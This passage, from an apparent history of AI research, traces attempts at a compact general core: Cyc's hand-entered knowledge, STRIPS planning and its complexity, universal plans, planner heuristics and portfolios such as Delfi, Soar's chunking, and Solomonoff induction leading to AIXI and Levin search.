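Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn much. In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense, including facts so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them, such as that people stop buying things when they die. Expert systems lacked this background knowledge and could fail absurdly. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a skin disease program that, given a description of a rusty car, diagnoses the car with measles.

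Their 1987 paper *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* set out a plan in three stages. People would first enter a broad store of knowledge by hand. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than people could teach it, which Lenat and Feigenbaum expected to happen around the mid-1990s. Eventually it would go beyond what people knew by doing its own research, as AM and EURISKO were meant to do. The forecast links the two pictures of intelligence, because knowledge would accumulate piece by piece until a general ability to learn took over.

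In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By his death in 2023, the project had used about 2,000 person-years, and Cyc held tens of millions of assertions. Rules and assertions aren't strictly comparable, because many assertions are simple facts, but Cyc had clearly grown far past its planned size. It had some commercial uses. Its team also experimented with gathering facts from text, but this never replaced manual entry.

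The threshold may exist and be higher than Lenat and Feigenbaum thought, and nothing in Cyc's history refutes that. But the plan was appealing because a determined team was supposed to be able to reach the threshold, and that forecast was wrong by decades.

### Search inside the knowledge

By 1977, some researchers had announced that AI was moving from search with little knowledge to programs that relied on large amounts of it. Newell doubted that this was a real paradigm change. He wrote that in the new programs "heuristic search invariably continued to show up", and that where it did not, the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge people had put in. He thought the dispute had only broadened the field to include searching memory.

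The programs in this section mostly support his view. DENDRAL generated candidate molecules and tested them, and EURISKO searched through fleet designs for more than a thousand hours. MYCIN searched much less, because its rules kept it to a few relevant questions. Cyc is perhaps the hardest to reconcile with the idea that inference can be simple. Its general theorem prover was too slow for so large a store of knowledge, so the team had to accumulate methods as well as facts. By Lenat's account, they ended up writing more than 1,000 specialised reasoning modules to do most of the inference.

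General methods did little without knowledge, so this history does not vindicate them, but it also counts against adding knowledge by hand. A program with several hundred rules could match specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, but those rules were no use for other subjects, and even with millions of entries, Cyc's knowledge did not begin to grow by itself. Richard Sutton later argued more broadly against building human knowledge into AI systems, but the difficulty in these projects was largely that people had to find the knowledge and write it down. A program that acquired its own knowledge from a vast number of examples might also end up with thousands of separate abilities, but it would not need an expert to spell out each one.

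## Planners meant to work in any domain

Some researchers kept working on general methods instead of turning to expert knowledge. Around 1970, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute needed a program to control a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. They kept GPS's means-ends analysis but stated every problem in one simple language. Their program, STRIPS, was a *planner*, a program that takes a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A planner is domain-independent if the same program accepts any problem written in its language.

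### Facts and actions

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) represents a situation as a list of facts, such as "box B is at location b". It gives each action preconditions, an *add list* of facts that the action makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false.

A standard puzzle has three blocks. C is on top of A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Only one block can move at a time, and a block is "clear" if nothing is on it. Moving A from the table onto B looks like this:

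- **Preconditions:** A is clear, B is clear, and A is on the table.
- **Add list:** A is on B.
- **Delete list:** A is on the table, and B is clear.

To apply the action, the planner deletes the facts on the delete list, adds those on the add list and leaves everything else alone. The action doesn't mention C, so C stays where it is. Assuming that whatever an action doesn't mention stays the same removed a serious practical problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated planning as one long logical proof, and after each robot movement it might have to prove that a box was still in the same place. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) proposed the assumption in *STRIPS*, a note they wrote before the program was finished.

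The add lists also replaced the table of connections that people had to write for GPS. If the goal is to have A on B, STRIPS looks for an action that adds this fact and finds the move above. A is not clear in the starting position, so clearing A becomes a subgoal. STRIPS then finds that moving C to the table has "A is clear" on its add list. The programmer only has to describe what each action does, and the planner can work out which goals it helps achieve.

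This did not make the search easy. A planner that puts A on B first has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A ends up underneath both. The shortest solution is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B, so the planner has to start on one goal, switch to the other, and return to the first.

In 1998, researchers adopted a common language for the first planning competition. Its manual, *PDDL*, says the language should express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its kinds of facts, the possible actions and their effects. Most planners also needed "advice" on how to search. A planner given only the physics has to work out for itself how to search, which makes PDDL a stricter test of a general method than GPS faced. A person still chooses the problem space by deciding which facts and actions to write down.

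### The cost of a general language

A problem described by *n* true-or-false facts has at most 2ⁿ situations. A shortest plan never visits the same situation twice, so it has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. But it can still be extremely long, as in the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

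The proof uses planning to imitate a computer. Some facts record which symbol is in each memory cell, others record what the machine is about to do, and a few actions carry out each step of its program. The goal is for the machine to finish and output "yes". A plan exists only if the computation ends that way, so a planner that was fast on every problem could quickly answer any question that a computer with limited memory could answer at all. The proof needs only actions with two preconditions and two effects.

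Theorists believe, but have not proved, that PSPACE-complete problems have no fast solution. If they are right, no planner can be fast on every problem in the language. The result does not rule out a planner that is fast on nearly all the problems people care about, few of which simulate a computer. Block-stacking is easy at any size if the plan need not be the shortest, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up.

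Bylander also found restrictions that make planning easy, such as giving actions no preconditions, or giving each action at most one precondition and having only a few goals. These cases seemed to need quite different algorithms, and means-ends analysis looked well suited only to problems without preconditions. Bylander guessed that the study of general planning would split into many special-purpose problems, with a general planner serving much as a programming language does.

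### A reaction for every situation

Another way to avoid slow planning is to do all of it in advance. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed a *universal plan*, which specifies what to do in each situation that might arise on the way to a goal. Schoppers's patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, describes a robot stacking blocks near a baby who knocks towers over, snatches blocks and throws them. An ordinary plan fails as soon as the baby interferes, but a robot with a universal plan looks at the blocks after each interruption and does whatever the plan specifies for that arrangement.

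In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that universal plans would be far too big. A robot that senses 100 independent yes-or-no facts could face 2¹⁰⁰ situations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If a computer filled in a table with one entry for each situation, at a billion entries per second, it would take about 40 trillion years.

A circuit can be much smaller than a table, so Ginsberg compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. Suppose the robot has 100 sensors and makes only one decision, whether to act or wait. Either answer is possible in each of the 2¹⁰⁰ situations, so there are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ plans. There are at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ circuits with *g* gates, *n* sensors and *a* outputs, because each gate is one of 16 types and each connection can come from any gate or sensor. With 100 sensors and one output, there are fewer circuits than plans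 until *g* reaches nearly 7 × 10²⁷. Most plans therefore need a circuit of at least about that size, however well it is designed.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this argument is not specific to planning. It shows that an arbitrary function of many inputs needs a huge circuit, which would also make vision impossible, since an image has so many pixels. But neither vision nor sensible action is an arbitrary function. For example, Bylander describes nine blocks with 90 facts, which would allow about 10²⁷ combinations if the facts were independent. There are only about 4.6 million ways to arrange nine blocks in stacks, because a block can't be in two places at once.

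One such challenge, from Ginsberg, was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown, and demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶ configurations. A circuit of 152 gates makes the decisions and controls a visual system, moving a few markers around the scene. One marker sits on the block to copy. The visual system finds another block with the same letter, and a second marker moves from there to the top of the pile. Blockhead moves blocks from the pile to the table until the one it needs is free, adds that block to the new stack, and goes on to the next letter. It works in every configuration because it does the same thing whichever blocks are in the way.

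Blockhead does much of its work outside the 152 gates. Ginsberg had already objected to a solution by Nilsson whose sensors reported how much of "fruitcake" was complete, since a sensor that specific nearly provides the answer. Chapman's visual operations are much more general, but the program carried them out by looking up the blocks in its own data. The markers also serve as a memory, so Blockhead's actions depend on more than the current scene.

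In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) explained the saving differently. Universal plans can contain variables, so a single rule for removing whatever is on top of the block you need works for every block. With *N* blocks there are roughly *N* to the power *N* situations, but the plan grows only in proportion to *N*³. For nine blocks, there are roughly 387 million situations, while *N*³ is 729.

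The two sides were closer than their titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that a robot could plan for all the reasonably likely situations, and Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended stored reactions as a way to save time by using more memory. They still differed on how much to store. Ginsberg pointed out that if a baby moves someone's block twice, that person will try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. It is hard to see how anyone could list all such responses in advance.

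*Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, 2000) shows that no method gives universal plans that are small, fast and certain to reach every reachable goal for all STRIPS problems, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. A universal plan can simply be a planner that finds the shortest plan from the current situation and takes its first step. Such a plan is small, but each decision may take extremely long. Storing every answer in a decision tree makes decisions fast, but the tree may be enormous. This limits what a compact core can do, but the limit applies equally to people and to every other system, and a small, fast mechanism could still handle the problems that actually come up.

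### Guidance from the problem statement

GPS relied on a person to rank the differences between situations. Later planners compute their own guidance from the PDDL description. A common method is to ignore every delete list, so that a fact stays true once it becomes true. A block can then be in two places at once, and a clear block stays clear after something is moved onto it. This simplified problem is much easier because, as Bylander noted, planning is fast when actions only require certain facts to be true and never make any fact false. The planner solves the simplified problem and uses the number of steps in that solution to estimate the distance to the real goal.

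In the three-block puzzle, there are three possible opening moves:

| First move | Estimated moves left | Actual moves left |
|---|---|---|
| C onto the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

The estimate identifies the right move, although nobody has given the planner any advice about blocks. The estimate for moving B onto C is too low because it ignores delete lists, so B still counts as being on C after the planner has moved it away.

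LAMA, a planner by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, won the 2008 competition's track for finding good, but not necessarily optimal, plans. It combines this kind of estimate with *landmarks*, which are facts that must be true at some point in every solution. "A is clear" is a landmark in the three-block puzzle, because A has to move and can't while C is on top of it. LAMA finds landmarks by working backwards. If all the actions that could achieve a necessary fact share a precondition, that precondition is also necessary. LAMA uses the number of landmarks still to be reached as another estimate of the remaining distance. Once it has found a plan, it keeps searching for a better one.

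Two fairly short procedures produce useful guidance in domains as different as block-stacking and parcel delivery, a job that once needed a person for each domain. This is probably the best evidence from planning for a compact core. But the simplification they use, ignoring delete lists, can also mislead a planner badly. In the simplified problem, a delivery truck never uses up its fuel, so the estimate doesn't show when the truck is about to run out.

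### Competitions and portfolios

The International Planning Competition, which has run every few years since 1998, tests planners on problems from many domains. In the *optimal* track a planner must find the best possible plan, while in the *satisficing* track any valid plan counts and better ones score more. In 2018, portfolio planners won both tracks. A *portfolio planner* holds several planning algorithms and either divides its time among them or picks one for each problem. Fast Downward Stone Soup, the satisficing winner, runs a fixed series of planners, each for a set time.

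Delfi, which won the optimal track, chooses one of 17 planners and gives it the full 30 minutes. In *Delfi*, Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues turn the structure of a problem into a greyscale image, 128 pixels on each side, from which a neural network trained on earlier problems predicts which planner is most likely to succeed. After the competition, they ran all 17 planners separately on the same problems. The results below compare Delfi with SymBA\*, the best of the 17, and with a planner guided by a stored table of solutions to simplified versions of the problem. The last column counts the problems that at least one of the 17 could solve, which is how many a perfect chooser would have solved.

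| Domain | SymBA\* | Stored-table planner | Delfi | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri-net alignment (20 problems) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Termes (20) | 18 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Spider (20) | 7 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Snake (20) | 4 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| All ten domains (200) | 121 | 99 | 126 | 144 |

No planner led in every domain, and the differences were large. SymBA\* solved every Petri-net problem but only 4 of the 20 Snake problems, while the stored-table planner solved none of the Petri-net problems. Having a suitable method evidently mattered more than having more time, since dividing the half hour equally among all 17 planners, at less than two minutes each, would still have solved 113 problems.

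Choosing well was harder, and Delfi beat its best component by only five problems. A second version, with the same 17 planners and a slightly different way of drawing the image, solved 105 problems and finished seventh out of 16, which is worse than dividing the time equally. Both versions had done much better on their training problems, so some of what the network had learned did not carry over to new domains. For the 2023 competition, Ferber, Katz and colleagues kept the approach in *Hapori Delfi* (2023) but enlarged the pool, drawing on the planners from 2018 and the components of any that were themselves portfolios. They credited the success of any portfolio mainly to the people who had written its components.

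People sometimes explain such results with the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in its best-known form in 1997. Suppose each of four closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all 16 arrangements are equally likely. Opening one box gives no information about the others, so no order of opening them finds a prize sooner on average. The theorem extends this to search in general. All search methods that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the candidates.

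But real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. Nearly all the assignments in that average, like nearly all the plans in Ginsberg's count, have no pattern, and Chapman's reply applies to both. A planner also reads a description of the problem, whereas the searcher in the theorem can only open boxes. The theorem therefore neither explains why SymBA\* did badly on Snake nor rules out a single method that leads everywhere. Bylander's result is more relevant because it concerns problems written in the planners' own language, but it also does not show how hard the problems in any particular competition are.

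A portfolio outperforms a single planner by holding more methods, each of which someone had to invent and add, so it is not a compact core. But it is a mild case of accumulated competences, because 16 of Delfi's 17 planners share the same basic search algorithm and none of the 17 was written for a particular domain. The 16 differ mainly in how they estimate distance to the goal and which states they skip. A portfolio can also be short in principle. Leonid Levin's universal search divides its time among all possible programs and takes only a few lines to describe.

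Delfi's choice of planner improves with training, but the planners it chooses from start each problem from scratch. In their 1970 note, Nilsson and Fikes hoped that STRIPS would reuse its solutions by turning a solution into a new action, replacing the specific objects in it with variables, and using that action as a single step in later plans.

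## Soar: one architecture and one way of learning

Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in 1982. The program turns the solution of each subproblem into a new rule, so that it does not have to solve the same one twice. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) present it in *SOAR* as an architecture for general intelligence, meaning the machinery that stays fixed while tasks and knowledge change. They wanted it to handle everything from routine jobs to open-ended problems, use whatever method suited each one, and improve at all of them. Soar was a new kind of candidate for a compact core because it was to have no built-in method and a single way of learning, whereas GPS had a single method and did not learn from its work.

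### Methods that nobody wrote

To make a system use several weak methods, a programmer would normally write a procedure for each and a way to choose among them. In 1983 Laird and Newell proposed an alternative, the *universal weak method*. Every weak method is a search through a problem space, and the methods differ only in small pieces of knowledge about the task. A system that always searches and applies whatever relevant knowledge it has should therefore behave as though it had the right method.

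Soar keeps all its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. A separate working memory holds the current goal, state and operator, along with anything else the rules need to examine. Soar repeats a short cycle:

1. All the rules whose conditions match working memory fire at once and add information to it. Some of this consists of *preferences*, for example that one move is acceptable, or better than another. The additions may trigger further rules, so this step continues until no new rule applies.
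2. A fixed procedure compares the preferences and makes the choice they favour, often of the next operator. The procedure contains no knowledge about any task.
3. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an *impasse*. It creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse and works on that with the same cycle.

An impasse can occur when candidates tie, when preferences conflict, when every candidate is rejected, or when nothing changes, for instance because no rule can carry out the chosen operator. GPS had only three types of goal, but in Soar any decision can become a separate problem to solve.

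The eight puzzle has eight numbered tiles on a three-by-three board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell, shown here as a dot.

| Start | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2 8 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 6 4 | 8 · 4 |
| 7 · 5 | 7 6 5 |

Soar can move the 6 down, the 5 left or the 7 right. If it has no rule for choosing, the three moves tie, and Soar creates a subgoal to evaluate each one. It has no rule that evaluates a move directly, so it reaches a second impasse and creates another subgoal, where it tries the move on an imagined board.

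Suppose a person has given Soar a way to score the result. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile into its goal position, −1 if it takes a tile out of its goal position, and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 scores 1, and the other two moves score −1. Soar records that moving the 6 is better than either alternative, which breaks the tie and ends the subgoal. It then makes the move on the real board.

At the next step, moving the 8 down and moving the 1 right both score 0. Soar treats them as equal and picks one at random, although moving the 8 leaves three more moves to the goal and moving the 1 leaves at least five.

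This behaviour is a weak method called hill climbing, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment. A person supplied a way to score positions and a rule that prefers moves with higher scores, but nobody wrote a hill-climbing procedure. If Soar can recognise the goal but can't score other positions, the same look-ahead produces depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying another. If Soar's knowledge includes the fact that an opponent makes every other move, it produces minimax, the standard method for two-player games.

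Soar came with 52 general rules for responding to impasses, including the suggestion to look ahead, so the claim that it has no built-in method is slightly too strong. Without these rules, it could fall into an endless series of impasses. Still, the rules were few and applied to any task. The program itself took up about 255 kilobytes of source code, of which 100 came from an existing rule system.

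### Learning from an impasse

Soar learns by *chunking*, which stores the result of solving a subgoal as a new rule. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar traces back through the rules that led to it to find the facts that existed before the subgoal. Those facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar leaves out facts that played no part and replaces the identities of particular objects with variables.

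When Soar evaluates moving the 6 in the eight puzzle, it learns a rule that a move scores 1 if it slides a tile into an empty cell that is that tile's goal position. The rule doesn't mention the number 6, because nothing in the evaluation depended on it, so it works for any tile, anywhere on the board. Soar also learns rules for preferring one move to another, so that similar ties no longer arise.

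This generality depends on how a person has described the board. Laird and colleagues had Soar learn 35 standard move sequences that together solve the puzzle from any starting position. When the board was stored as a simple grid of numbers, Soar needed 112 rules, because it couldn't find a tile's neighbours without also examining the tile's number and absolute position. As with GPS, a person found the better representation, which described the relations between tiles directly and reduced the number of rules to 61.

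The idea of chunking came from psychology. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom used it to explain why people speed up with practice along much the same mathematical curve in many different tasks. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) considered two other ways to build a general learner. One was to combine several learning mechanisms, as John Anderson had done with the six in his ACT\* system. The other was to have the program reason about how to improve itself, as EURISKO did. They preferred a single simple mechanism because it was the most parsimonious option, though they admitted it might not be adequate.

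Steier, Laird and colleagues report in *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (1987) that the Soar group adopted the hypothesis that chunking was sufficient for all learning, "at first tentatively, but then with increasing commitment". On this view, Soar learned many kinds of things because it solved many kinds of problems. The group had not tested the hypothesis decisively, partly because nobody had a good classification of the kinds of learning. Learning facts was an obvious difficulty, since chunking stores the results of Soar's own problem solving and a new fact comes from outside. The group was trying to get around this by giving Soar problems whose solution would store the fact in a rule.

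### What practice achieved

On one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 positions without learning. With chunking turned on, it examined 15, because rules learned in the first few moves helped with later ones. When it repeated the problem, it examined 10. When it had instead practiced on a problem with a different start and goal, it examined 16 positions on the original problem.

R1-Soar was a more serious test. R1 was an expert system with 3,300 rules that the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how the parts of a computer order should fit together. The Soar group rebuilt about a quarter of it. In an early version they described the operators and constraints of the task but gave no advice on which operators to choose, and then added advice in two stages. These are the results for one small order:

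| Rules of advice added by people | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Decisions on a repeat | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

Two rules of advice cut the number of decisions by 86%. Without that advice, Soar could make up for it by learning, but it needed more rules because each one was more specific. The same architecture could therefore solve a problem by search when it knew little and go almost straight to the answer when it knew a lot.

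The fall to 7 decisions came when Soar repeated an order it had already completed, which makes it less impressive. Steier and colleagues report that learning on one R1-Soar task had little effect on others. In a later trial with 15 typical orders, some learned rules were too general and led Soar down the wrong path on other orders, which slowed it down.

Another version of Soar designed sorting algorithms. Because of its earlier learning, it made 90 to 97% fewer decisions when it designed the same algorithm again, but at most 20% fewer when it designed a different one. Steier and colleagues thought the second reduction would have been larger if they had built more of the system's reasoning in Soar.

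These results are consistent with a compact core in Soar's learning mechanism, since chunking worked without modification on puzzles, computer orders and algorithms. They don't suggest a compact core in what Soar learned. That knowledge helped less as tasks became less alike, as one would expect if it were a collection of separate skills.

### Rules that cost more than they save

Counting decisions leaves out the time each one takes. Soar has to keep checking whether the conditions of its rules hold, and every new rule adds to this work. In *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured two things on eight tasks: the number of *actions*, the smallest steps that rules carry out, and the time Soar spent per action matching rules to working memory. In the table, multiplying the first two columns gives the third,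 apart from rounding.

| Task | Reduction in actions after learning | Speed per action (1 = before learning) | Overall speed-up | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight puzzle | 6.53 times | 0.15 | 0.99 | 11 |
| Two queens | 5.21 times | 0.06 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Route on a grid | 13.54 times | 0.06 | 0.85 | 14 |
| Magic square | 6.59 times | 0.04 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 0.89 | 10.27 | 10 |
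| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | 0.83 | 5.16 | 4 |
| Water jugs | 9.13 times | 0.57 | 5.22 | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | 0.45 | 5.04 | 14 |

Learning reduced the number of actions in every task, but it didn't save time in the first four. In the magic square task, five new rules made each action 25 times slower, so Soar took four times as long overall. Only these four tasks, out of several dozen in Soar's history, had this problem. But a system that is supposed to learn all the time, without supervision, needs some assurance that learning won't slow it down severely.

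The grid task shows why matching a learned rule can take so long. Soar has to travel between two points four steps apart, and each point has a list of the four points connected to it. After solving the problem, Soar learns a rule that applies whenever a path of four connected points leads from the current position to the destination. The rule is very general because the path can turn in any direction. But to find out whether it applies, Soar follows all 4 connections from the starting point, all 16 two-step paths, all 64 three-step paths and all 256 four-step paths. That makes 340 partial matches, compared with 4 at each step before learning. Soar can't use its knowledge to guide this search or stop it early, because the matching happens below the level at which Soar makes decisions.

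Two other factors made matching slower. Rules that took a lot of work to match had somewhat more conditions than rules that took little, 23.2 on average against 18.2. Soar also checked conditions in a poor order, which accounted for half to three-quarters of the matching work in the four bad tasks. A better order helped, but finding the best one could take an hour for a single rule, and even the best order couldn't prevent exponential growth in the worst case.

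Tambe and colleagues considered discarding rules that took more computing time than they saved. But Soar couldn't examine its own rules, and the group didn't want a fixed procedure to choose which ones to drop because it might fail in unforeseen situations. A time limit on matching had a similar flaw, since it might cut off a rule that was controlling an important device at a critical moment.

They solved this by making the rule language less expressive. In the original language an attribute could have several values, so "connected to" could list all four neighbours of a point. In the restricted language each attribute has only one value, so a point has separate attributes for its neighbours above, below, left and right. The grid rule now describes one route, such as up, right, up, right. It needs only 4 partial matches, and in general the work of matching a rule grows in proportion to its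 number of conditions.

Each restricted rule covers fewer cases than the general one. A four-step path can end at 25 different points, so Soar needs 25 restricted rules to replace the general rule. Together these need only 100 partial matches, against 340 for the general rule. With ten steps, by the same formulas, the restricted rules need 1,210 partial matches and the general rule needs about 1.4 million. Most of the general rule's matches come from finding every route to each point, when one route is enough.

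The change worked in practice. In the original eight puzzle, learning increased the total running time from 28.7 to 34.6 seconds. In the restricted version, it reduced the time from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, although Soar needed 86 rules instead of 11 to cover the same situations. Soar needed only five rules for the magic square in either version, and the restricted one ran in 2.7 seconds after learning instead of 18.7. When both versions learned from scratch on 20 random eight-puzzle problems, the restricted one was faster on every problem, even though it made more decisions.

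Restricting the rules would not help with some tasks. If each destination lies at the end of its own branch of a tree, Soar needs a separate rule for every branch, and matching the full set takes as much work as matching the single general rule. That work does build up gradually, and only for branches that Soar has met. Large numbers of restricted rules can also slow Soar down, even if each is quick to match. With 142 restricted rules in one grid task, Soar's speed per action had fallen to 46% of its original value. Tambe and colleagues hoped that parallel computers would solve this.

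Newell's trade-off between generality and power therefore also applied to the learned rules. One short rule could cover many cases, but only because Soar searched extensively each time it checked the rule. A longer list of narrow rules was often faster.

### More memories and more ways to learn

In the 1980s Soar had one long-term memory and one way of learning. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a larger system:

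| Part | What it provides | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Skills and knowledge of what to do | Chunking |
| Numerical preferences, which special rules create | Estimates of how much reward an operator will bring | Reinforcement learning adjusts the numbers after each reward |
| Semantic memory | Facts, such as the meanings of words or a map of a building | The agent stores facts deliberately, or people load them |
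| Episodic memory | Snapshots of past situations | Soar stores one automatically after each decision |
| Spatial-visual system | Images and three-dimensional scenes, real or imagined | No established mechanism, though an image memory is experimental |

Each addition met a need that chunked rules had not met well. Semantic memory exists partly because rules take longer to match as working memory grows. Soar therefore can't keep all its knowledge in working memory, and looks up facts in semantic memory when it needs them. Reinforcement learning helps Soar make uncertain choices that other preferences don't settle. Chunking can't yet handle these choices because it requires a subproblem to give the same result every time. The spatial-visual system can work out whether a vehicle on a certain path would hit something, which is hard to do efficiently with symbols alone.

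The 1987 article listed eleven hypotheses about general intelligence, including that rules are the right form for all long-term knowledge and that chunking is the general learning mechanism. Soar's later history is strong evidence against the strict form of both. Laird and colleagues wrote in 1987 that any missing ability might force a change to the architecture, though they expected to add most of the missing abilities without major extensions.

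A less strict version of the compact hypothesis fits the evidence better. In about 35 years Soar gained only a handful of major parts, none of them for a particular subject, while Cyc ended up with more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules. Soar has controlled more than 20 robots and flown simulated military aircraft. Rosie, a Soar agent that takes instruction in ordinary language, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles. Researchers also saw enough similarities between Soar and two other architectures, ACT-R and Sigma, to propose a common model of how such systems should work. But the groups did not work in isolation, since Soar's method for retrieving facts originally came from ACT-R, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

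So if Soar has a core, it is moderate in size. But the core explains only part of what Soar's agents can do. The program that flew the aircraft has more than 8,000 rules, and Rosie starts with a lot of knowledge about language and tasks.

Laird's working assumption is that some missing abilities, such as creativity and analogy, can come from knowledge within the existing architecture rather than new mechanisms, as the language abilities of Soar agents already do. He is less sure about common sense, emotion and further kinds of learning. He rated Soar on 15 abilities that a general agent should have, giving eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". In 1990, Newell had given Soar a "yes" for learning from experience, but Laird gave it only a "partial", in part because agents can't learn new tasks from scratch.

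After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He thinks the largest gap is that Soar can't start with its architecture and some initial knowledge and develop itself into an agent that is capable at many tasks. Rosie makes little progress without close guidance from a person, and it can't learn new abstract concepts by itself.

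## Universal induction and AIXI, from theory to working approximations

Soar's builders started with a working program and kept adding what it lacked, while other researchers started from mathematics. They ignored limits on computation and asked how an agent with no knowledge of any subject should learn and act. The best-known answer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Its definition fits on one line, so it is a far more compact candidate for a general core than GPS or Soar. AIXI combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction with the standard theory of how to choose actions when outcomes are uncertain.

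### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a short program can print "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

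The length depends on the programming language or, in the formal theory, on the *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes 5,000 bits. Any program in B can then be turned into a program in A by adding those 5,000 bits. An interpreter in the other direction also has a fixed length, so a string's complexity in the two languages differs by at most a fixed amount, however long the string is. This result is called the invariance theorem.

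No program can work out the complexity of every string. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will ever finish.

### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff's *universal prior* gives each program of *L* bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 5-bit program has a weight of 1/32, and each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the predictor takes all the programs that have printed the sequence correctly so far and compares the total weight of those that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

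In this small example, the sequence so far is 010101. Only three programs fit it, and their lengths are invented.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 | 1/32 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1s forever | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| Repeat 0101011 forever | 11 | 1/2,048 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 64 to 2 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 64/67, or about 96%. The predictor learns only by discarding programs that got something wrong, so if the next bit is 1, it discards the first program. The second program then has two-thirds of the remaining weight, and the predictor gives another 1 a probability of two-thirds.

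This limits the number of mistakes. Suppose the predictor always bets on the more probable bit, and the shortest program for the whole sequence has *K* bits. Every wrong bet eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, so *K* + 1 mistakes would leave at most 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾. But the correct program is never eliminated, so at least its own weight, 2⁻ᴷ, always remains. The predictor therefore makes at most *K* mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

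A similar limit applies when chance affects the sequence, as long as a program can calculate the true probabilities. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) gives a proof that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the program's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693, so the average squared error over a million predictions is below 0.0007.

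The theory assumes only that some program generates the data, or at least its probabilities. But the predictor could make a billion mistakes on a sequence whose shortest program has a billion bits. The method is also not computable, which Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, call its main drawback. It is an odd kind of compact core because, although the weighting rule is tiny, the predictor is competent in every domain only by starting with every possible program and keeping the ones that work.

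### Levin search

Weighting programs by length also gives a way to solve problems. Leonid Levin recalls noticing that constructions like those of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff yield a search method as fast as any other, up to a constant factor. It works on problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number.

Levin search runs all programs side by side, giving each program of *L* bits a 2⁻ᴸ share of the computing time. It checks each program's output and stops at the first correct solution. If a program of *L* bits would solve the problem in time *T*, including the check, Levin search takes at most 2ᴸ × *T*, according to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002).

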